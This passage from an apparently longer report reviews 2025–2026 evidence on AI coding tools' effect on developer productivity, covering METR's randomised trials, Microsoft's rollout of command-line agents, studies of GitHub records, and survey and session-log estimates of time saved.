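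Willison suspected that a learning curve explained the result. More than half of the participants had never used Cursor. About a quarter of the group got faster with AI, including the one developer with over 50 hours of Cursor experience. Rush replied that developers in earlier studies had no more experience with their tools and sped up anyway, so inexperience does not explain why this trial came out differently. The team also saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Rush accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, which the trial could not test. But he added that heavy AI users may get worse at programming without it, which would raise the measured speedup even if AI helped them no more than before.

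The setting is the main reason to be careful about applying this result to small firms. A startup in its first months has little code, and none of its developers have five years of experience with it. Becker and colleagues say their findings are consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, though they tested neither. If those speedups are real, a new firm would gain most early on and less as its product comes to resemble the projects in the trial.

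The trial has been influential, partly because few others were independent of the companies selling the tools. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, counts the trial as the first independent randomised one among the studies it covers.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, as open-source developers were starting to use agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It kept the basic design of the first trial and recruited 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

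*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but Bowley (2026) complains in *METR's developer productivity research* that people shared the result as proof of an 18% productivity boost. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

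Participants in METR's trial had to do about half of their tasks without AI, and more developers than before said they were unwilling to. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The people who refused were likely to be those who expected the most from AI, so if their expectations were right, the trial lost the developers with the largest gains. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to say no.

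Developers who did join could still choose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they held some back because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer reported avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four. AI would cut the total from 20 hours to 12.4, a saving of 38%. If the developer left the four tasks where AI helps most out of the experiment, the measured saving would be 10%.

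More data went missing after tasks were randomly assigned, because some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One developer finished none of those tasks. If developers gave up mainly on the tasks that were slowest without AI, the finished tasks would make unaided work look faster than it is.

Agents also made it hard to say how long a task took. A developer might set an agent to work, switch to something unrelated and come back when it had finished. Counting the whole wait makes AI look slow, while counting only the minutes spent on prompts and checks could make it look very fast. Participants weren't sure how much time to report. Some also said the quality of their work differed depending on whether they used AI, in which case the times with and without AI aren't for quite the same product.

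METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true effect for these developers. It also thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. But the missing developers probably include the most active users of AI, who are the people that claims about 10x developers describe.

### Could the data hide a 10x developer?

METR released the data, so others could look for exceptional individuals in it. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 6% across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a large difference, so the 12% is probably an overestimate.

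TFD then estimated the effect of AI for each developer, using a model that lets the effect vary between people. The largest estimated gain was a 25% reduction in time, a multiplier of 1.33. Such models pull extreme estimates towards the average, because with roughly 14 tasks per person an extreme result could easily be luck. The top developer's real gain could therefore be somewhat larger, but it is unlikely to be close to tenfold on these tasks, since a gain that large would stand out even in a small sample.

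Expressed as multipliers, the main results so far look like this:

| Trial | AI tools | Measure | Multiplier (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peng and colleagues | GitHub Copilot, 2022 | Time on one set task | 2.3 |
| Cui and colleagues | GitHub Copilot | Completed tasks | 1.26 (1.06–1.46) |
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7, early 2025 | Time on own tasks | 0.84 (0.72–0.98) |
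| METR, returning developers | Tools of late 2025, including agents | Time on own tasks | 1.22 (0.92–1.61) |
| METR, new developers | Tools of late 2025, including agents | Time on own tasks | 1.04 (0.92–1.18) |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the researchers measured different things. This is a problem throughout the field. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in studies of AI coding assistants, while a typical study used five.

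TFD also makes a rough adjustment for the missing data. It assumes that half of the tasks and developers are missing and that the missing half resembles the most favourable cases in the sample. This raises the estimated time saving to 20%, or a multiplier of 1.25. The method would underestimate the saving if the missing tasks are ones that AI does ten times as fast, because the sample contains no tasks like that.

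Suppose a developer held back half of their work, measured by the hours it would take without AI, and that AI does this half ten times as fast and saves 6% of the time on the half they submitted, as in TFD's overall estimate. The total time falls to 0.47 + 0.05 = 0.52 of the original, so the developer is about 1.9 times as fast. To be ten times as fast, the developer would have to hold back nearly nine-tenths of their work, and AI would have to do all of it instantly.

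This makes it hard to believe that someone who submitted a fair share of their ordinary tasks was a 10x developer. The trial did not measure developers who refused to join. Some of them may be several times as fast with AI, and the tenfold gain that one participant described, from 20 hours to 2, is at least plausible for a single task. But that figure is the developer's own estimate, and the first trial showed that such estimates can be far off.

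### Trials of coding agents in 2026

Researchers published several experiments on agents in 2026, but there still seems to be no randomised result comparing professionals using that year's agents with professionals using no AI. In a large study at Microsoft, Murphy-Hill's team found that engineers who adopted agents merged about 24% more pull requests, but the engineers chose whether to adopt them.

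In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, within 50 minutes. Half, chosen at random, used an agent that edited their code directly. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

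The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Beginners in this group did as well as more skilled students, whereas skill still made a difference in the chatbot group. But the agent users then did much worse on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered a large effect. Everyone then had to add new features to their game without the agent. The agent users did only slightly better at this, and they did worse once the researchers adjusted for their more complete starting code.

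This suggests that some of the time saved on a first version is lost in later work, at least when a person has to do that work without an agent. An earlier experiment is more reassuring. In Borg (2025), a two-phase study with 151 participants, mostly professionals, some people extended a Java web application with or without AI, and new participants then developed the result further without AI. Code written with AI was no harder to change. Both findings can be true, because Borg's second group had never seen the code before, so it made no difference to them whether the original programmer had understood it. In a small firm, the person who wrote the code often has to fix it, so the loss of understanding matters more.

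The most recent experiment, METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same program, a script for fine-tuning an AI model, run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as Opus 4.6 users got in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Because the pilot compared two AI models, it measures how much the tools have improved but not how much faster people work with AI than without it. The result suggests that findings from 2025 may understate what current tools can do. Nobody had to work without AI, which avoids the main obstacle in METR's earlier trial, and counting only active human time avoids having to decide how to count the hours when an agent runs by itself.

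A much larger experiment took place in August 2026, but its results are not out yet. Bennett and colleagues (2026) registered the one-day trial in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, with 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services firm, and expected about 5,000 to turn up. They assigned each person to no AI, to GitHub Copilot with a small Claude model, or to Copilot with a choice of Claude models including the strongest tier, Opus. Participants had two blocks of three and a half hours, each with seven programming tasks, and hidden tests graded their code.

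Two features of the trial matter for small firms. About 2,500 of the participants work in areas such as sales and marketing and typically can't code, so the trial should show how much software such people can produce with AI. In one of the two blocks, participants get their instructions as a transcript of a conversation in which a non-technical person explains what they need. Founders often get their requirements in this form, and the researchers predict that AI will help less with it than with a precise specification. They also predict that people who know more about coding will gain more from AI, whereas Cui's team found that less experienced developers gained more from Copilot.

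Even this trial could miss a tenfold gain. The outcome is the share of available points that a person earns, so if people without AI earn 40% of them, a perfect score with AI is only 2.5 times as high. The researchers also removed every task that the strongest model solved at its first attempt. That makes sense for studying what people add to AI, but it leaves out the tasks where the gain in speed would be largest. The trial also can't provide a meaningful multiplier for non-coders, because the researchers set that group's score without AI to zero instead of measuring it.

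### What timing a task leaves out

Random assignment makes the slowdown METR found hard to dismiss, but the result applies only to tasks that somebody has already defined and is willing to do by hand. Levie expects agents to work mostly on things that nobody does today. Those tasks have no completion time without AI to compare against, so they can only be judged by the value of the result. In a 2026 survey, METR began asking developers about value and speed separately.

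Timing one task at a time can also understate the gain for developers who run several agents at once. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand, or two and a half with an agent, of which only half an hour needs the developer's attention. A trial that times the task from start to finish will show that it takes 25% longer with AI. But a developer who runs four such tasks together spends two hours of attention on work that would take eight hours by hand. That would be a fourfold gain if switching between agents took no time or effort and the developer had other useful work to do while waiting.

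METR has considered randomising by developer instead of by task, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks from the trial, and it could count everything they produce. But more developers would refuse to take part, since they might have to give up AI completely. The estimates would also be less precise for the same number of participants.

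Trials that assign AI to individual developers don't fully capture its effect on their colleagues. Suppose the developers with AI submit twice as much code, and teammates without AI have to review it. Those teammates have less time for their own work, so the gap between the two groups grows, even if the team as a whole delivers little more than before. A trial could also understate AI's benefit if developers with AI build tools that help everyone. Researchers would have to randomly assign AI to whole teams or firms to find out whether ten people can do the work of a hundred.

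## Records of the code that developers ship

The systems that store software code record who made each change, when, and whether the project accepted it. Researchers can use these records to follow thousands of developers at their ordinary work without asking anyone to give up AI. But the records show only what people produced, so researchers still have to estimate what they would have produced without the tools. In three large studies from 2026, developers who adopted AI tools produced between 24% and 65% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The one team that also counted software releases found a much smaller increase in those.

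### How to estimate what would have happened

Researchers first have to find out which developers use AI and when they started. Companies have logs of which days each engineer used a tool. For public projects on GitHub, researchers look for traces, such as a settings file for the tool or a note crediting the AI as co-author of a change. This method misses AI users who leave no trace and includes people who tried a tool once and gave it up.

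Comparing developers who use AI tools with those who don't would be misleading, because the most productive people often adopt first. At the software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), early adopters already opened far more pull requests than their colleagues before they had the tools. Researchers usually address this by comparing changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose adopters go from 10 pull requests a month to 14 while everyone else goes from 6 to 7. The estimated effect is 4 − 1, or 3 a month. This is right only if adopters would also have gained 1 without AI, an assumption that economists call parallel trends. Researchers can't observe what adopters would have done without AI, but they can check whether the two groups moved together before adoption.

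The assumption fails if people adopt AI because they are about to do more work. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 GitHub developers who adopted Claude Code. In the month of adoption, the number of programming languages a developer used rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. Agents may let people work in languages they don't know, which would help a small firm whose two developers have to cover everything. But Quispe and Xu warn that someone who has decided to build an app in an unfamiliar language may install Claude Code for that project. The new project would then raise output in the month of adoption. About two-thirds of the increase remained after they excluded every change that credited Claude, so many adopters were probably either in a burst of new work or using AI without crediting it.

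### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

In early 2026 Microsoft's engineers could use two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, though fewer had access to Claude Code. Engineers run both from the command line, a text window where they type instructions. Murphy-Hill and colleagues selected engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January and had regularly merged pull requests before then. They counted the pull requests these engineers merged each day until 29 April.

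To estimate what the adopters would have merged without the agents, the researchers built a synthetic control, a stand-in based on employees who had never used either agent. They randomly divided a sample of these employees into ten groups and calculated each group's daily average. They then fitted a statistical model to the previous 15 months of data to find out how the ten averages tracked the adopters' output. From 5 January, the model used only those averages to predict what the adopters would have merged if their output had kept the same relationship to their colleagues' output.

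Adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but the intervals overlap so much that the drop could easily be due to chance. Sixteen weeks is long enough to see a novelty effect wear off but too short to show whether hastily written code slows the same engineers down a year later.

This method accounts for anything that affects everyone, such as holidays or company-wide deadlines, but not for something that affects only the adopters, such as a spring product release that many of them were working on. The researchers ran a placebo test that treated 6 October 2025 as the rollout date. A sound method should find no effect at that date, and the estimate was −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%. Adopters were probably not already pulling far ahead of their colleagues in the autumn. But the test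 can't detect whether engineers picked up an agent in January because they were starting a busy new project.

A second analysis compares each engineer's weeks with one another, so lasting differences in skill or seniority between engineers cannot affect it. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they did not use one, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days.

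This result doesn't show that using an agent full-time raises output by 50%, because the number of days an engineer works could affect both agent use and output. Suppose an engineer merges one pull request per working day and agents make no difference. In a week with four days of leave, the engineer can use an agent on only one working day and merges one pull request. In a full week, the engineer may use it on five days and merges five. Output would appear to rise steeply with agent use. The analysis adjusts for weeks that were unusual for the whole company, but not for one person's holiday or for a week of small tasks that happen to suit an agent. Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore treat the result as an association, but they note that an earlier Microsoft study by Heilman and colleagues adjusted for effort and still found gains.

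Among engineers who used only one of the two agents, weeks with Copilot CLI had 25% more merged pull requests than weeks without it, while weeks with Claude Code had 11% more. This surprised the researchers, because developers elsewhere tended to prefer Claude Code. Engineers may have used the two agents for different tasks, or GitHub may have tailored its agent to Microsoft's way of working. Microsoft owns GitHub, sells AI tools and employs all three researchers. They disclose this and report no explicit pressure.

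The engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, with chat and agent modes, so 24% is the extra gain from adding a command-line agent. If Copilot had already produced the 26% gain that Cui's team found in its Copilot experiments, and the two gains multiply, the engineers would complete about 1.6 times as many pull requests as with no AI (1.26 × 1.24).

### Open-source projects where the gain faded

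Results were less encouraging among earlier adopters of Cursor, the AI code editor that most developers used in METR's first trial. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) matched 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Half of the adopting projects had three or fewer contributors, which makes them closer in size to a small firm than Microsoft is.

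In the first month, developers on these projects added three to five times as many lines of code and made 55% more commits, which are saved sets of changes. The gain disappeared after two months. Averaged over the whole period, lines added rose by 29%, while commits rose by a statistically insignificant 3%. The same pattern appeared among projects that stayed active, so the decline was not simply due to open-source projects becoming inactive.

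One possible reason is that hasty code made later work harder. Warnings from automated code checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both stayed high. The researchers estimate that complexity slows projects down, but that it would have had to roughly triple to cancel the gain from Cursor. They think many developers probably also became frustrated and stopped using the tool. The gain in output persisted in months when people were still editing their Cursor settings.

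Murphy-Hill and colleagues think the contrast with Microsoft is real and suggest two reasons for it. The first is that the agents of 2026 are better than the Cursor of 2024 and early 2025. The second is that a project's average can fall as the tool spreads from enthusiasts to people who use it less, whereas they followed the same engineers throughout. Employment probably matters too, because an engineer whose manager and teammates use an agent has more reason to persist with a frustrating tool than a volunteer does.

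Earlier experience with AI is another possible explanation. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied the same method to projects that adopted agents able to write whole pull requests, mostly in mid-2025. In 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI tools, commits rose by 36%, and output was still higher six months later. In 117 projects that already used AI code editors, commits rose by only 3% on average. They infer that agents add little for teams that already use AI.

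That second estimate is imprecise, though. Its standard error implies a 95% interval from about −14% to 23%, so a substantial gain is still possible. Microsoft's engineers had also used AI in their editors for years before the command-line agents arrived, but they merged 24% more with the agents. Diminishing returns therefore don't explain why the gain lasted at Microsoft and faded in the Cursor projects.

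### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its developers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company came close to its target in the tenth month.

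The announcement alone had little effect. Developers opened about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the number kept growing as they used it more. After strict adjustment for other month-to-month changes at the company, the estimated gain was about 1.5 times. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them. The adjustment may also remove some of AI's real benefit, because better models reached everyone at about the same time.

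The added pull requests were larger than before, and more of them were new features and bug fixes, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase. The company paid for as much AI as its developers wanted, so the researchers regard the result as an upper bound for typical firms.

Startups may benefit more than older firms. The gain appeared mainly in parts of the company's codebase created since 2022 and was barely visible in the oldest parts. This is consistent with what METR's researchers suggested, that AI helps more with new projects than with large, mature ones.

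### Who checks the extra code

At the company with the doubling target, the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers more often approved changes without comment. The company did not have to undo or repair a larger share of its changes, which suggests that quality did not fall, at least for problems that surface within months.

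If a developer who used to review five pull requests a week now has ten, at an hour each, reviewing them takes a quarter of a 40-hour week unless the developer checks each one less carefully or leaves more of the checking to software. In a firm of two or three people, the reviewer is also busy directing agents, and so is probably more tempted to skim.

Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described similar pressure, which they blamed on the number, size and quality of pull requests and on submitters who take too little responsibility for their work. They also said that AI reviewers helped them work faster and catch problems. About 61% of reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) saw low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as at least a minor problem, including 26% who called them a major one.

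Public GitHub data in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) show that projects merge agents' pull requests faster than people's. Projects also merge more of the agents' pull requests without any recorded review, though this has become less common. Faster merging can therefore mean that people check less, so it is a poor sign of productivity by itself.

Agarwal and colleagues found that warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39% after projects adopted agents, much as they had after projects adopted Cursor. These increases don't clearly show that the code itself got worse, because they are totals for a whole project and a project with more code will have more of both. After adjusting for the amount of code, the researchers who studied Cursor found no significant effect on warnings and about 9% more complexity. Software engineers also designed the complexity measure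 for code that people have to read, so complexity may matter less if agents do most of the later work. But a firm that relies on agents for that work will have trouble when one gets stuck and a person has to read the code.

Another way to judge code is to see how soon somebody has to change it. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects. Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. Some code may last only because nobody uses or understands it, so durability doesn't prove quality. People usually made the changes to agents' code, so a team can later spend the time an agent saved on maintenance.

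### From more code to more software

A small firm needs products that people use, however many pull requests go into them. The most direct evidence on whether AI tools help developers ship such products comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which combined GitHub records with Microsoft's data on AI use for more than 100,000 developers. The study matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people had the tools. It measured output at every stage from lines of code to releases, which are finished versions that a project makes available to users.

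The gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, expressed as multipliers, shrink on the way to a release:

| Stage | Autocomplete of 2022 | Interactive agents of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | 3.3 | 8.4 |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Pull requests opened | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Developers who adopted interactive agents, which work alongside a developer as Claude Code does, changed 8.4 times as many lines of code but made only 1.2 times as many releases. The increase in lines is close to the eightfold increase that Anthropic reports for its own engineers. From the same records, someone could call these developers eight times as productive by counting lines, or 20% more productive by counting releases.

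To test whether people adopt new tools when they are busy, the researchers repeated the analysis for two products without AI, a paid GitHub subscription and Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine. The subscription had no lasting effect, but Docker users' commits settled at a level 23% higher. Some of the gain from AI may therefore reflect busy periods, though the rise in commits with interactive agents was much larger, at 109%.

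These figures average each person's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 50 to 100. Occasional programmers gained the most. Commits rose by 62% among the most active quarter of developers, who are probably more like a startup's engineers.

#### Why so little of the gain reaches a release

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a chain of stages. At each one, somebody has to combine the output of the previous stage with human effort, for example by turning code into a coherent change or several changes into a product worth releasing. If the previous stage's output rises by a factor A and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage rises by a factor of

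[θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the one before it, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution, here between the previous stage's output and human effort. The researchers chose the values that best fit the results for autocomplete, θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. This elasticity is close to zero, the value in Amdahl's law, so extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows.

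With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of finished files by only 59%. The same formula gives increases of 20% for pull requests and 9% for releases. Interactive agents did better than that, probably because they also help with later stages, such as by summarising a change for its reviewer. The formula also underestimates the gain for people who use the time saved on coding to test and polish the product, because it holds their effort at each later stage fixed. To gain more than this from AI, a firm has to speed up the later stages or move people to them.

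#### More apps but no more use

Developers are also publishing more new apps. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser have more than doubled since 2023, and a long decline on Google's Play Store has ended. But Demirer and colleagues found that total use of each month's new apps in their first three months had not increased on any of the three stores. On Apple's store, which shows ratings but not downloads, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

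The extra apps may be worse, or good ones may be harder to find among so many. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, releasing ten times as many apps probably wouldn't bring a founder ten times as many customers. App store data also leaves out software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, where a single new feature can be worth a lot to a few customers.

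### How the counts can rise without more value

Lines of code are the easiest count to inflate. A developer can add lines by accepting a long solution where a short one would do, or by copying code instead of reusing it. Deleting unnecessary lines may improve the product but doesn't raise the count.

The number of commits depends on how often someone saves their work, so an afternoon's programming can produce one commit or ten. The number of pull requests is harder to inflate because a project has to accept them. But a developer can split one feature into five pull requests, and a reviewer with a long queue may accept work they would once have sent back. A pull request that corrects a spelling mistake counts as much as one that wins a customer. Once managers make the count a target, everyone has a reason to raise it, which is why He and colleagues checked the size and type of the added pull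 requests.

Small choices in how researchers analyze the data can also change the result. Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of their analysis, varying details such as whether to count lines or pull requests. When they treated every line as separate evidence, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that people changed code written by Devin, an agent that works largely by itself, sooner than code written by humans. But a single edit often changes many lines of a project at once, and when the researchers allowed for that, only 3 of the 22 comparisons still showed a difference.

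The wider literature has the same problem. Researchers have used 187 measures, with about five in a typical study, so two papers on "productivity" may share almost none. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund found that even to measure how long a task takes, some researchers timed developers while others asked them to rate their own speed. The papers also named 44 background factors that could affect the results, such as experience with the tool or task difficulty. The typical paper discussed one of these, while METR's first trial discussed 21.

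AI also looks better when studies rely on developers' own perceptions. In Wittig and colleagues' review, 71% of those results favoured AI, compared with 55% of results from objective measures.

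## Estimates of time saved, from surveys and work transcripts

Developers who refuse to give up AI won't join a randomised trial, but they can estimate how long their work would have taken without it. Researchers can also give a language model the log of a working session and ask it for the same estimate. Both methods are inexpensive and can include the heavy AI users whom trials tend to miss. But nobody does the work without AI, so every multiplier depends on a guess about how long it would have taken. The published multipliers range from about 1.1 to almost 12, partly because people are answering different questions that seem the same.

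### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years but had used coding agents for only seven months. For speed, METR asked them to estimate how long their tasks would have taken without AI. For value, it asked three versions of one question: how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would still have produced without AI.

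The median answer was 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the version of the question. The months and fraction versions should have given matching answers, since someone who needs two months to do a month's work produces half as much per month. They differed noticeably, so the result depends partly on the wording.

METR also asked one of the value questions for three dates. The median answer was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5. The 2025 figure is close to the speedup that developers in METR's first trial believed they were getting at about that time, when AI was in fact slowing them down. The 2026 figure could contain a similar error, although the tools have improved a lot since then.

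METR found its respondents through GitHub, university directories, social media and its own contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and those with strong views on AI may have been the most likely to answer. People at startups reported larger gains than others, which could mean that AI helps small firms more or that startups attract enthusiasts. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR tentatively suggests this is because they know how badly people have overestimated AI's help before, but they may also do different work.

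Seven respondents, about 2% of the sample, put their multiplier at 10 or more on at least two of the value questions. METR went through their answers in detail and could not confirm any of the claims. It reviewed the public work of two and is confident that both overstated the gain. Two others described agents doing things that METR found hard to believe. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspects that the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge.

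### Why speed runs ahead of value

When AI makes one kind of task faster, people do more of it. Some developers in the second trial told METR that they attempted different tasks with agents, choosing ones that suit AI. The question "how much faster are you?" then has at least two correct answers, one for the tasks people used to do and one for the tasks they do now.

A note by METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who divides an eight-hour day between writing documents and pull requests. A document takes one hour, and a pull request takes five hours by hand or one hour with AI. The value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so the engineer does best by spending half the day on each. That produces four documents and 0.8 of a pull request without AI, and four of each with AI.

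| What the multiplier compares | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to do the old day's tasks | 8 hours | 4.8 hours | 1.7 |
| Value of a day's work | √(4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.8 | √(4 × 4) = 4 | 2.2 |
| Time to do the new day's tasks | 24 hours | 8 hours | 3.0 |

The increase in value lies between the two speed figures because the engineer benefits from doing more pull requests, but would never have spent 20 hours writing four of them by hand. METR shows that this order holds whenever people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. In practice they often don't, and then the order may not hold.

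Someone thinking back over the past week will naturally compare how long the new tasks took with how long they would have taken without AI, which gives the largest estimate of the speedup. METR was surprised that its survey did not show a wider gap between speed and value. It had in mind cases like an academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on a small website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. If AI doesn't help with the other 36 hours of work, the whole week's work would have taken 156 hours without it. The academic can truthfully claim to be 3.9 times as fast, even if the website has little value.

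### Estimates from 5,305 coding sessions

Work logs record what people did without relying on them to remember it or describe it fairly. Amy Deng, a researcher at METR, collected 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven members of METR's technical staff ran in January 2026. For each person and day, Deng divided the estimated time the work would have taken without AI by the time the person spent working with it, and called the result the time savings factor.

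Deng measured the time with AI by counting every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, however many agents the person wrote to. To estimate the time without AI, Deng used GPT-4o to summarise the agent's side of each session while keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same successful result. Deng told it to allow no time for failed or abandoned work, setting up agents, or fixing trivial bugs that a person would not have made.

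Deng checked the model against 34 human estimates. Four staff members supplied 26 of these for their own sessions, and a fifth person estimated the other eight from the finished pull requests and the issues behind them. On average the model came within a factor of two to three of the human figure, though some misses were larger. It distinguished long tasks from short ones well (the correlation was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale), but its estimates were usually higher than the human ones. Because the human figures were also estimates, the check shows how closely the model agreed with people but not how accurate it was.

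The seven people's factors ranged from 2.1 to 11.6, or from about 1.5 to 13 after allowing for day-to-day variation. The person with the highest factor, whom Deng calls Technical Staff A, ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Staff A writes detailed plans, with instructions for checking the result, so an agent can sometimes work alone for one to three hours. Meanwhile, Staff A starts agents on other projects, and often has more than ten terminal windows open. Several agents can then finish work during a period that counts only once as human time. In the most extreme session, Staff A typed two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools. The model estimated that this would have taken 785 minutes by hand, 196 times as long as it needed Staff A's attention.

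Staff A also used Claude Code for more than 11 hours a day on 26 days of the month. Multiplying those hours by the factor gives roughly 130 hours of unaided work per day, or about what 16 engineers would do in eight hours each. Of the results in these studies, this is the closest to one person doing the work of a large team, but Deng believes the true productivity multiplier is substantially lower and treats each person's factor as a "soft upper bound".

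The model probably overestimated the time saved, for several reasons. It evaluated each session separately, so its estimates could include work that a later session undid or had to repeat. It tended to count a session as successful if the user left without complaining. The staff mostly do work they specialise in, so they would have been faster by hand than the generic engineer the model used for comparison. When Deng asked several of them how much Claude Code had sped up their tasks on particular days, they all gave lower estimates than the model's.

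The sessions also leave out everything people did without Claude Code. The person with the lowest factor, 2.1, used it for only 1.3 hours a day. If they worked at their usual speed for the rest of an eight-hour day, they got about 1.2 times as much done overall. A person's overall gain could exceed their factor if AI helped even more with work outside these sessions, such as writing or research in a chatbot, although Deng doubts that it did for these seven people.

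### Work that people do only because it is cheap

The most important reason to discount the factor is that some of the work, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks", would not have been worth doing by hand. In an August 2025 survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, Anthropic (2025) found that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. Examples include interactive dashboards, documentation, extra tests and experiments that were not worth running by hand. METR checked eight pull requests by one person and found that 3.5 were work the person would otherwise have skipped. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the hours that all eight were estimated to take without AI.

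The 47% comes from one person and a handful of tasks, so it only illustrates how large the problem can be. Suppose 10 hours with AI produce what would have taken 60 hours by hand, a factor of 6. If 47% of those 60 hours would have gone into things nobody needed, only 32 hours were useful and the multiplier drops to 3.2.

Such work usually has some value, and Kwa suggests a way to estimate the minimum. Most people at METR speed up less than 25-fold on code of this kind. Someone who spends an hour on it instead of writing important code by hand presumably thinks the result is worth at least as much. If the code would have taken 25 hours by hand, each of those hours is worth at least 4% of an hour of important work. Including this value raises the multiplier in the example above only from 3.2 to 3.3. The estimate assumes that people choose sensibly how to spend their time.

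However, people leave some valuable work undone because it is slow and tedious. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have paid for four years of that work, so the time saved exaggerates the gain, but the drop in errors is still a real improvement. A founder can value such a result by asking what the firm would have paid for it, which may be much less than the cost of the hours it would have taken.

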